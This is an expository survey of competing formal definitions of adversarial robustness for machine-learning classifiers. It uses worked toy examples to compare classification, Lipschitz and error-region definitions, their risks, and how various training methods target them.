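# Competing definitions of robustness for machine learning classifiers: what each guarantees and what it does not

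## What a robustness definition has to specify

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an image, an email or a file, to one of a fixed list of classes. It is robust if small changes to an input do not alter the class it assigns. For example, a photograph of a panda should still be classified as a panda after someone changes its pixels too slightly for the eye to notice. Many accurate classifiers fail this test. These failures matter most where someone gains by causing them, as spammers and malware writers do, and where a mistake can do serious harm, as in driving or medical diagnosis.

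Researchers agree on little beyond this. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) reports no consensus on what robustness to such changes means. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) describes many notions in use, some only implicit in a training method, and no systematic comparison between them. A network can satisfy one definition and fail another at the same input, so a claim of robustness means little unless its author states which definition it uses.

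### Scores, distances and a four-pixel image

A classifier receives its input as a vector x of n numbers. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784 and each number is a brightness between 0 and 1. From x the classifier computes a vector of scores f(x), with one score fᵢ(x) for each class i, and it predicts the class with the highest score:

$$\text{predicted class of } x = \arg\max_i f_i(x)$$

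Many neural networks end with a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that one can treat them as probabilities. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that the scores change continuously with the input, while the predicted class jumps when the input crosses a decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie for the highest score. Much of the disagreement between definitions comes from whether they are based on the scores or the class.

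A definition also has to specify how to measure whether a perturbation is "small". A norm gives the size of the perturbation, which is the difference between the altered input x′ and the original x. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists the usual norms. L∞ is the largest change to any single entry, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, and L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. People also use L0, the number of entries that change, though it is not strictly a norm because doubling a perturbation does not double it. Given a norm and a radius ε (epsilon), the perturbation set, or ε-ball, of x contains every input within distance ε of x.

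Whether a prediction is robust at a given radius can depend on the norm. For example, a classifier might score class A by adding the first two pixels of a four-pixel image and class B by adding the last two. For the image x = (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4), the scores are 1.2 and 0.9, so the classifier predicts A. The L∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1. Lowering the first two pixels by 0.1 and raising the last two by 0.1 gives 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, which flips the prediction. That change has an L2 length of 0.2, so it falls outside the L2 ball of radius 0.1. The most damaging change inside the L2 ball lowers the first two pixels by 0.05 and raises the last two by 0.05. The scores become 1.1 and 1.0, and the prediction stays A.

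If A is the right answer, the flipped image is an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the term informally, as is usually done, as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real example and makes the model give the wrong output. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, or to find a counterexample. The property might be that a ball contains no adversarial examples. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it decides every query given enough time.

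### The adversarial examples of 2013 and 2014

Two groups discovered the problem independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues started from computer security in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first presented in 2013). Their attacker wants a malicious PDF file to pass as harmless, and so minimises the classifier's score for "malicious" while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. They left the choice of distance to the application because it should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. A spammer can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Someone tampering with a PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, so the files they can reach do not form a ball around the original.

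Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that makes an image classifier output a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The search determines the radius, which is not fixed in advance. With an average distortion of about 0.0065, they got the image classifier AlexNet to label several unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits from MNIST, adversarial images with a distortion of about 0.06 fooled the classifier every time, whereas it still labelled about half the images correctly under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly legible.

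A fixed radius under L∞ came with Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued from the precision of the data: an image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than that. It reacts anyway, and they blamed simple addition. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size m, an adversary who moves each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. That shift grows with n, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. (In the four-pixel image, where m is 1 for the difference between the two scores, the shift is 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4, which is more than the margin.) Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the same idea to a whole network by stepping once in the direction that raises the training loss:

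$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x, y)\right)$$

Here y is the true label of x. Their experiments show that a radius means little without details of the data. On photographs they used 0.007, which matched the size of the smallest bit in the image encoding. On MNIST they used 0.25, reasoning that the digits are nearly black and white and people can still read them after such a change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used 0.1, but on data they had rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

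### Five choices

Dreossi and colleagues define the search for an adversarial input by three constraints: which altered inputs are admissible, how far they may be from the original, and what change in behaviour the adversary wants. Comparing definitions requires a somewhat finer division.

1. The label with which one compares the perturbed prediction. It can be the classifier's own prediction on the original input, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the perturbed input.
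2. How far the output may move. One can forbid a change of class and ignore the scores, or limit the movement of the scores and ignore the class.
3. Which inputs the guarantee covers. Local robustness concerns chosen inputs, such as the images in a test set, and global robustness concerns every possible input. Between them lie definitions that average over the data distribution, the probability distribution from which inputs come.
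4. Whether all perturbations count or only a share of them. A definition over all perturbations fails on a single counterexample in the ball, however rare. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) objects that such a yes-or-no measure carries limited information. The alternative is to ask how large a share of random perturbations causes an error.
5. The perturbation set itself, meaning the norm, the radius, the scale of the data and any further limits, such as pixel values that must stay between 0 and 1. It need not come from a norm: rotations, changes of brightness and misspelt words are perturbations too.

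The claim "the model is robust at epsilon 0.1" depends on the norm and the scale of the inputs. For a classifier of images with 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, L∞ allows every pixel to change by up to a tenth of the full range, and the Euclidean length of the whole change can reach 2.8. Under L2, that length can be at most 0.1, so a change spread evenly over the image moves each pixel by at most about 0.0036, less than one step of an 8-bit scale. Under L0, no pixel may change at all. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead, even the L∞ version allows each pixel to change by only a tenth of one brightness level.

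A claim of robustness "under L∞, with pixels between 0 and 1" still doesn't specify whether the model gives the right class throughout the ball or merely the same class, whether its confidence may collapse as long as the class stays the same, whether the claim covers a thousand test images or all images, and whether it was tested on anything beyond random perturbations. The method of testing can change the result greatly. Casadio and colleagues found that more than 98% of randomly drawn perturbations satisfied the property under test, but when they ran a verifier over whole balls, on smaller networks, an ordinarily trained network passed on no more than 1.5% of the images.

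### Four formulas

Casadio and colleagues wrote down four definitions that differ mainly in how far the output may move. Each covers a single input x with true label y and every x′ in its ε-ball. Classification robustness (CR) is the simplest:

$$\mathrm{CR}(\varepsilon, x):\quad \forall x':\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max_i f_i(x') = y$$

CR requires y to be the highest-scoring class for every input within distance ε of x. It does not specify how much higher y's score must be, so a very small margin is enough.

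Strong classification robustness (SCR) replaces the comparison between classes by a threshold η (eta) on one score:

$$\mathrm{SCR}(\varepsilon, \eta, x):\quad \forall x':\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f_y(x') > \eta$$

This condition requires the true class's score to stay above η everywhere in the ball. The scores are softmax probabilities, and η is usually 0.52.

Standard robustness (SR) drops the classes and bounds the movement of the whole score vector by δ (delta):

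$$\mathrm{SR}(\varepsilon, \delta, x):\quad \forall x':\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \|f(x')-f(x)\| \le \delta$$

This means that every input in the ball has scores within δ of the scores at x. The norm on the right measures distance between outputs and can differ from the one on the left.

Lipschitz robustness (LR) takes its name from the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz and ties the permitted movement of the output to the movement of the input:

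$$\mathrm{LR}(\varepsilon, L, x):\quad \forall x':\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \|f(x')-f(x)\| \le L\,\|x'-x\|$$

This means that anywhere in the ball, the scores change by at most L times the distance that the input moved. A tiny change to the input can therefore cause only a tiny change in the scores, whereas SR allows a change of up to δ at any distance within the ball. However, L is hard to interpret. Casadio and colleagues remark that nobody has a clear idea of what it means for two probability distributions to be at most twice as far apart as two images.

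The four-pixel classifier satisfies some of these properties and fails others. In the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, it fails CR because B's score can exceed A's. It still satisfies SR with δ = 0.2 and LR with L = 2 when the outputs are also measured under L∞, because neither score moves by more than 0.2. After a softmax, the probability of A is 0.57 at the original image and can fall to about 0.475 inside the L∞ ball, which violates SCR at η = 0.52. Inside the L2 ball of the same radius, that probability never falls below about 0.525, so SCR narrowly holds.

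LR as written compares every perturbed input only with x. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a function that returns its input if the input is rational and 0 if it is irrational. At the input 0, this function satisfies LR with L = 1 for every radius, even though its values jump in every neighbourhood of 0. The Lipschitz property in the survey by Huang and colleagues is stricter because it compares all pairs of inputs in the region.

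The name CR also covers two different properties. Casadio and colleagues require the classifier to predict the true class y throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues require it to keep the class it predicts at x, and Huang and colleagues require it to predict a single class throughout the region. These versions coincide when the classifier is right about x. When it is wrong, the true-class version fails because x belongs to its own ball, but the predicted-class version can still hold. Brau and colleagues warn that a model may then be confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood, so they also report robust accuracy, the probability that a random input is both correctly classified and robust in the predicted-class sense. This equals the probability that the true-class version of CR holds.

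### What different training methods aim at

The four definitions grew out of attempts to train better networks, and Casadio and colleagues assign each method a property as its goal.

| Training method | What it adds to ordinary training | Property it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Altered copies of the training inputs, with the original labels | CR |
| Adversarial training | The most damaging perturbation that an attack can find for each input | SR |
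| Lipschitz training | Limits on how strongly the network can amplify a change | LR |
| Logical constraints | A penalty computed from a formula | SCR, SR or LR, depending on the formula |

Data augmentation is the oldest and simplest of these. An engineer picks a transformation that should not change the label, such as added noise or a slight rotation, and adds transformed copies to the training set. The goal is CR, but random copies are a poor way to reach it. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise with mean zero has an expected effect of zero on any linear score, so training rarely includes the perturbations that cause errors. In the experiments by Casadio and colleagues, small networks trained with data augmentation were easier to attack than those trained without it. Augmentation helped a large 18-layer network, but less than the other methods did.

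Adversarial training goes after the harmful perturbations directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{r \in S} \text{loss}(\theta, x+r, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the worst perturbation r from an explicitly stated set S. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the parameters θ that minimize the resulting loss, averaged over the data distribution D. Casadio and colleagues read this as training for SR, but it matches SR only loosely, because the loss contains the true label y and has no term for the scores at the unperturbed input, which SR uses as its reference point. If the loss is the cross-entropy, −log f_y, and stays at or below some value c over the whole ball, then the probability of the true class never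 falls below e^(−c). This is effectively SCR with a threshold of e^(−c), so a worst-case loss of 0.65 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.52. Their experiments do not settle which reading is right, since adversarial training made networks more resistant to attacks on both SR and SCR.

Adversarial training uses attacks that only approximate the inner maximum, so it minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues observe. The trained network therefore has no robustness guarantee.

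The Lipschitz approach dates from the first paper on adversarial images, in which Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. They noted that the product of such bounds limits the amplification of the whole network. The eight bounds they list range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 790,000. A small bound rules out adversarial examples, though a large one does not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) acted on this idea by keeping the Lipschitz constants of linear, convolutional and aggregation layers below 1. Such a bound holds between any two inputs, so it guarantees more than LR at a chosen x.

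Training with logical constraints starts from the formula, and a system called DL2 translates each inequality in it into a penalty. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) gives the penalty for t ≤ t′ as max(t − t′, 0), which is zero when the inequality holds and grows with the violation. The trainer adds the penalty to the ordinary loss with a chosen weight. CR cannot be trained this way because arg max jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. SCR was introduced as a substitute. Its threshold gives the penalty max(0.52 − f_y(x′), 0), which falls smoothly as the true class gains probability.

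The scope of a constraint can also change unnoticed when it is used in training. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) distinguishes constraints that relate two samples from the training set from constraints over the ε-ball around an input. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, a robustness constraint of the first kind held in 94.5% of cases without any special training. That figure does not cover the untested inputs in the ε-balls.

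### Properties by which to compare definitions

The most basic way to compare definitions is by logical strength. One definition is stronger than another if every classifier that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, perhaps after converting parameters. Two definitions are incomparable if each admits a classifier that the other excludes.

Definitions differ in the information they need. Some require true labels, either for the original inputs alone or for every perturbed input as well. Labels for perturbed inputs are available only if someone can determine the correct answer for points that have never been labelled. Other definitions need only the classifier and unlabelled inputs. Definitions also differ in whether a fixed classifier's robustness can change when the input distribution changes.

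A robustness definition is compatible with accuracy if a classifier that is right about every input could satisfy it. If no such classifier could, the definition penalises correct behaviour on some inputs. A related question is whether robustness is learnable, meaning that an algorithm can find a robust classifier from a finite number of examples when one exists.

A definition is monotone under relaxation if every classifier that satisfies it still satisfies it when a parameter is loosened, which means a smaller ε, a larger δ or L, or a lower η. This needs a proof for each definition, though people tend to assume it, for instance when they infer robustness at radius 0.05 from a result at 0.1.

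Finally, checkability is the extent to which a verifier can determine whether a classifier meets the definition. It depends on how hard that problem is in principle and on whether the definition can be written in a form that a program can process. A human observer's judgement is harder to write in that form than a score or a distance.

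## Which label the perturbed prediction is compared with

A definition based on the predicted class has to compare the prediction on a perturbed input x′ with some label. The choice of label matters near the boundary between two classes, where a small change can turn a member of one class into a member of the other. For most photographs it makes no difference, because a slightly altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda.

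### Three definitions and a stronger one

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted existing definitions by which label the perturbed prediction is compared with. Let h(x) be the class the classifier predicts for x, and c(x) the true class.

- Under the prediction-change definition, x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ h(x). The true class plays no part.
- Under the corrupted-instance definition, x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier receives a corrupted version of x and should still recover the label of the original.
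- Under the error-region definition, x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The error region is the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and an adversary succeeds by moving x into it.

Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls the corrupted-instance definition "constant-in-the-ball", because the classifier must predict the single class c(x) throughout the ε-ball. She calls the error-region definition "exact-in-the-ball", because the classifier must match the truth at every point of the ball.

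The true-class version of classification robustness (CR) holds at x if the ball around x contains no adversarial input in the corrupted-instance sense. The predicted-class version holds if the ball contains none in the prediction-change sense. None of the formulas for CR, SCR, SR and LR includes c(x′), the true class of the perturbed input.

Each definition leads to two measures. Adversarial risk fixes a radius ε and gives the probability that an input from the data distribution D has an adversarial x′ within that radius. For the error region this is

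$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}_\varepsilon(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\exists x':\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ h(x') \ne c(x')\right]$$

The other measure, which Diochnos and colleagues call robustness, fixes no radius. It is the average distance from an input to its nearest adversarial x′:

$$\mathrm{Rob}^{\mathrm{ER}}(h,c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\inf\{r:\ \exists x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le r \ \text{ and } \ h(x') \ne c(x')\}\right]$$

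Replacing c(x′) with h(x) gives the prediction-change version, and replacing it with c(x) gives the corrupted-instance version. A low risk and a large average distance are both good. The distance is infinite for an input that has no adversarial x′ anywhere.

Diochnos and colleagues call a definition "strong" if it combines two conditions, h(x′) ≠ c(x) and h(x′) ≠ c(x′). With only two classes, c(x) and c(x′) must then be equal, so a strong adversarial example never changes the true class. They trace the idea to *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), which uses a slightly narrower definition. In that paper, a perturbation is adversarial if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives x and x′ the same class, and the tested classifier agrees with the reference at x but disagrees at x′. An input that the classifier already gets wrong is therefore an ordinary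 error and does not add to the adversarial risk.

Another common definition describes adversarial examples as perturbations that flip a prediction from correct to incorrect. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) calls this definition "often the most intuitive and widely accepted". The definition requires h(x) = c(x) and h(x′) ≠ c(x), so it is the corrupted-instance definition restricted to inputs that the classifier gets right.

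### A boundary at 0.50 and a classifier at 0.52

A one-dimensional example makes the differences easy to compute. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true class is 1 from 0.50 upwards and 0 below. The classifier predicts 1 only from 0.52 upwards, so it misclassifies the 2% of inputs between 0.50 and 0.52. The perturbation radius is 0.1.

Under the prediction-change definition, an input has an adversarial x′ if the input lies within 0.1 of the learned boundary. These inputs run from 0.42 to 0.62, so the risk is 0.20.

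Under the corrupted-instance definition, the classifier should assign class 0 throughout the ball around any input below 0.50. It fails for inputs from 0.42 to 0.50, because their balls reach 0.52, and these inputs contribute 0.08. For inputs from 0.50 upwards, it should assign class 1 throughout the ball, but it fails up to 0.62, which contributes 0.12. The total is again 0.20, although the two definitions can disagree in other cases.

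Under the error-region definition, an input is vulnerable if a perturbation can move it into the interval between 0.50 and 0.52. Every input from 0.40 to 0.62 meets this condition, so the risk is 0.22.

A strong adversarial example must lie in that same interval, where the classifier wrongly predicts 0, and the original input must have true class 1. Only inputs from 0.50 to 0.62 qualify, so the risk is 0.12. The classifier gets inputs between 0.50 and 0.52 wrong even without perturbation, so Suggala and colleagues would exclude them and get 0.10. The correct-to-incorrect definition also excludes them, so its risk is the corrupted-instance risk minus 0.02, or 0.18.

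Moving the learned boundary changes the ranking completely:

| Learned boundary | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (perfect) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| None (always predicts 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The prediction-change risk is the same for a perfect classifier as for one that is wrong 30% of the time, and it is lowest for a classifier that predicts the same label for every input. The corrupted-instance risk is higher for classifiers with large errors, but it is the same for the perfect boundary and the one at 0.52.

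The average distances behave similarly. With the boundary at 0.52, an input is on average 0.2504 away from a changed prediction, 0.2502 from an adversarial input in the corrupted-instance sense and 0.2402 from the error region. Correcting the boundary to 0.50 lowers the first two distances to 0.25, so by these measures the classifier becomes very slightly less robust when it becomes perfect. The distance to the error region becomes infinite because no errors remain.

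### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues identify two conditions under which the choice of label makes no difference. Initial correctness means that the classifier labels the original input correctly, h(x) = c(x). Truth proximity means that every x′ within ε of x has the same true class as x, c(x′) = c(x).

If both conditions hold at x, then h(x) = c(x) = c(x′) for every x′ in the ball. Comparing h(x′) with any of these three labels therefore gives the same result, so x′ is adversarial under all three definitions or under none. If both conditions hold for all inputs outside a set of probability zero, the risks at radius ε are equal.

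The same argument gives a bound for the imperfect case. If at least one of the conditions fails for a share p of the inputs, the definitions can disagree only about those inputs, so any two of the risks differ by at most p. In the one-dimensional example, truth proximity fails within 0.1 of the true boundary, which makes p equal to 0.20. The perfect classifier reaches this limit, with risks of 0.20 and 0. (The average distances can differ even when the risks agree, because they also depend on adversarial inputs further away than ε.)

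If the classifier labels the original input correctly (initial correctness), the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are equivalent. If no allowed perturbation changes the input's true label (truth proximity), the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent.

When a classifier misclassifies the original input, the prediction-change definition can count a correction as an adversarial perturbation. For example, the classifier with its boundary at 0.80 wrongly puts the input 0.75 in class 0, although the true class is 1 throughout the ball. Raising the input to 0.81 corrects the mistake but counts as adversarial because the prediction changes. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, reject prediction change as a measure of a whole network's robustness because a trivial network that always gives the same incorrect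 answer satisfies it. Under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, a misclassified x is itself adversarial, at distance zero.

If truth proximity fails instead, correct predictions can count as successful attacks under both prediction change and corrupted instance, and errors can go undetected. A perfect classifier correctly predicts 0 at 0.45 and 1 at 0.55, but the move from one to the other counts as a successful attack under both definitions. The classifier with its boundary at 0.52 predicts 0 at 0.41 and everywhere within 0.1 of it, so this input is robust under both definitions. But its ball includes 0.505, where the true class is 1 and the classifier is wrong.

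### Rules that require several bits to be 1

To see how much the definitions can differ in an actual learning problem, Diochnos and colleagues chose one simple enough to solve exactly. An input is a string of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the distance between two inputs is the number of bits in which they differ. The true class is given by a monotone conjunction, a rule that outputs 1 if every bit in some chosen set is 1 and 0 otherwise. The learned classifier is also a monotone conjunction, possibly with a different set. Let |c| and |h| be the number of bits that the true rule and the learned rule, respectively, require to be 1.

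The prediction-change robustness follows from counting zeros. If the learned rule outputs 0, an adversary who wants to change the prediction must turn every required bit that is 0 into a 1. On average half of the |h| required bits are 0. If the rule outputs 1, which happens with probability 2^(−|h|), one flip is enough. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Rob}^{\mathrm{PC}}(h) = \frac{|h|}{2} + 2^{-|h|}$$

Reaching the error region takes a different attack. The adversary only needs an input on which the two rules disagree. They can satisfy the shorter rule, which takes at most min(|h|, |c|) flips. If this happens to satisfy the other rule as well, they set to 0 one bit that only the other rule requires. So whenever h differs from c,

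$$\tfrac{1}{16}\min(|h|,|c|) \ \le\ \mathrm{Rob}^{\mathrm{ER}}(h,c) \ \le\ 1 + \min(|h|,|c|)$$

The corrupted-instance robustness lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2, so it depends on the length of the learned rule, as prediction change does.

Suppose the learned rule requires 20 bits to be 1 and the true rule requires 3. Changing the prediction takes about 10 flips on average, while reaching an error takes at most 4. If the 3 true bits are among the 20 learned ones, reaching an error takes only about 1.5 flips on average. The adversary sets the 3 true bits to 1, and the classifier will almost certainly still output 0 because some of the other 17 bits are 0. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the average for the same pair of rules is about 8.9 flips.

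The risks at a fixed budget differ even more. For an adversary who may flip four bits, the formulas give a prediction-change risk of 0.6%, a corrupted-instance risk of 12.8% and an error-region risk of 100%. The prediction-change risk is low because a rule that requires 20 bits outputs 1 for only about one random input in a million, so four flips rarely change its prediction. This stability is of little use for getting the right answer, since the true rule outputs 1 for one input in eight.

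The paper's experiments tested whether real learning algorithms produce such rules. Inputs had 100 bits, and the true rules had 30 different lengths between 1 and 100, with 500 runs per length. FIND-S, a textbook algorithm, starts with the rule that requires all 100 bits. For each example of class 1, it drops the bits that are 0 in that example. It learned from 7,232 examples per run. When the true rule requires 20 bits or more, such a sample almost never contains an example of class 1, so FIND-S keeps all 100 bits. In those runs, prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness were both about 50 flips, half the length of the learned rule. Error-region robustness was about half the length of the true rule, or roughly 10 flips for a true rule of 20 bits.

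An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed any of this, because the learned rules had an average error below one in ten thousand for true rules of 14 to 99 bits.

The second algorithm came from Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability, which treats evolution as a form of learning. This swapping algorithm searches by adding, removing or exchanging one bit at a time. At the accuracy used in the experiments, its learned rule never requires more than 8 bits and is therefore never longer than the true one. For true rules of 20 bits or more, all three measures were nearly equal, at about 4 flips according to the formula for prediction change. How much the definitions differ therefore depends on the algorithm, and the choice of definition can also change how two algorithms compare. For a true rule of 20 bits, FIND-S looks about twelve times as robust as the swapping algorithm under prediction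 change, but only two and a half times as robust under the error-region definition.

### Whether a perfect classifier can fail

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default, chiefly because a classifier that is always right has an empty error region and therefore zero risk at every radius. The same classifier can have a large risk under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions.

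The corrupted-instance definition can assign a higher risk to a perfect classifier than to one that always predicts the same class. Gourdeau gives the example of parity, where the true class depends on whether the number of ones in some set of bits is odd or even. Flipping any bit in the set changes the true class, so with a budget of one flip, a perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 1. A constant classifier has a risk of 1/2 on uniformly random inputs. Gourdeau proves a similar result for monotone conjunctions. If the true rule requires k bits to be 1, a perfect classifier has a risk of (k + 1)/2^k against one flip, while a classifier that always outputs 0 has a risk of 1/2^k. For k = 3, these risks are 0.5 and 0.125.

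In the one-dimensional example, the constant classifier scores better than the perfect one once the radius exceeds 0.25. It is reasonable not to demand robustness at such a radius, but choosing a sensible radius requires knowing how close the classes come to each other. That is partial knowledge of the true classes at perturbed inputs, which the corrupted-instance definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

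The error-region definition can also seem harsh. Suppose inputs occur only between 0 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 1, the true boundary is at 0.35, and the classifier puts it at 0.50. The classifier is right about every input that occurs. With a radius of 0.1, its prediction is also constant around each of them, so its prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are zero. However, inputs between 0.25 and 0.30 can reach points just above 0.35, where the classifier is wrong, so its error-region risk is about 0.08. Gourdeau uses a similar case to show that neither risk bounds the other. Whether this should count against the classifier depends on whether anyone can produce inputs in the gap, as an attacker who controls the input usually can.

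The strong definition also does not penalize a perfect classifier, since it requires a mistake at x′. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses a definition of this kind. It counts a perturbation as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, and it excludes perturbed inputs outside the task's domain, for which the classifier need not have an answer. This definition ignores the mistakes a classifier makes when the true class changes and the prediction does not change to match.

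### When the true class changes and the prediction does not

In the one-dimensional example, the inputs from 0.50 to 0.62 have strong adversarial examples and account for 0.12 of the error-region risk of 0.22. The inputs from 0.40 to 0.50 account for the other 0.10. The classifier labels these inputs correctly, but the adversary can move them across the true boundary into the strip where the classifier still predicts the old class.

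In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define an invariance adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within the radius of a correctly classified x and has a different true class, but receives the same prediction. A classifier is vulnerable to these when it reacts to too little. They use the term sensitivity adversarial examples for the more familiar kind, where the classifier reacts to too much and its prediction changes although the true class does not. Invariance examples do not count as adversarial under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definitions, because those compare the prediction on x′ with the original prediction and the original label, and it matches both.

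Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits to find out whether such examples exist at the radii people use. Their program takes an image, say an 8, and searches the training set for the closest image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changes the 8 to look more like that image, within the permitted distance. The method builds on *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and does not use the classifier under attack. One author also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

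Of 100 automatic attacks using L0 perturbations, which changed about 26 pixels on average, 55 succeeded. Under L∞, automatic attacks succeeded 21% of the time at radius 0.3 and 37% at radius 0.4. Hand-made images succeeded more often, at 26% for radius 0.3 and 88% for radius 0.4. So at radius 0.4, a person can usually turn one digit into another within the ball where a robust classifier is supposed to give every image the same label.

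The choice of label matters most for guarantees. Zhang and colleagues had trained a network with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of the MNIST test images correctly under every L∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the hand-made examples it agreed with the human labels on 12%, about what random guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof is valid for the corrupted-instance definition, but it does not guarantee correct answers at radius 0.4, which is what the error-region definition requires.

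Robust training appears to make this problem worse. On the successful automatic examples at L∞ radius 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the human labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that radius never did. These percentages rest on few cases, because only a minority of the 100 images had changed label. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks for increasing radii, and those trained for larger radii agreed with people less often.

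A network this insensitive can still score well on the test set for two reasons. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the set contains few images that lie between two digits. Some crude features also predict the label well within the set. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of pixels brighter than one half, which should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8 but is fairly predictive of an 8 in MNIST, even under perturbations of 0.4. A network that relies on such a feature can classify the test images correctly and robustly while ignoring the strokes that people look at.

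A smaller radius does not solve the problem in general. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true classes if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. Suppose a distance is not aligned at x. Then the nearest input of a different class, x₂, is closer to x than some input x₁ of the same class. If the ball around x is too small to include x₂, it also excludes x₁, so a classifier can be constant in the ball and still get x₁ wrong. If the ball includes x₂, a classifier that is correct at x and constant in the ball must get x₂ wrong. For example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a perturbation of L2 length 19, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

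An aligned distance would remove the dilemma, but constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new input perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### The price of labels for perturbed inputs

Test sets contain labels only for the original inputs, so Wang and colleagues say the error-region definition typically cannot be measured and use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Gourdeau notes that the corrupted-instance definition also makes sense when there is no fixed true class, for instance when annotators disagree and the same input can carry different labels. The error-region definition assumes a function c that assigns a class to every input.

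Some inputs have no meaningful true class. Most points in the space of possible images look like noise, and a person asked which digit they show would refuse to answer. Tramèr and colleagues add a "garbage" class for these inputs and do not count a perturbation as an invariance example if the perturbed input falls in that class. This fixes the definition, but someone still has to decide which inputs belong in the garbage class.

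Diochnos and colleagues answer the objection about labels by separating the definition of robustness from its measurement. One can adopt the error region as the definition and use the other two as estimates where the true class of x′ is unknown. This seems right, and by the bound derived above, the estimate can be wrong by at most the share of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong or whose true class changes within the radius. An ordinary accuracy test measures how many inputs the classifier gets wrong, but someone has to look for the class changes, and for images that means asking people.

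Automatic labels are a poor substitute for human labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that the algorithm used in earlier work to generate invariance examples does not label them correctly, and therefore used human labels. With those labels, training on invariance and sensitivity examples together made a network relatively robust against both, and worked better than training on one kind after the other.

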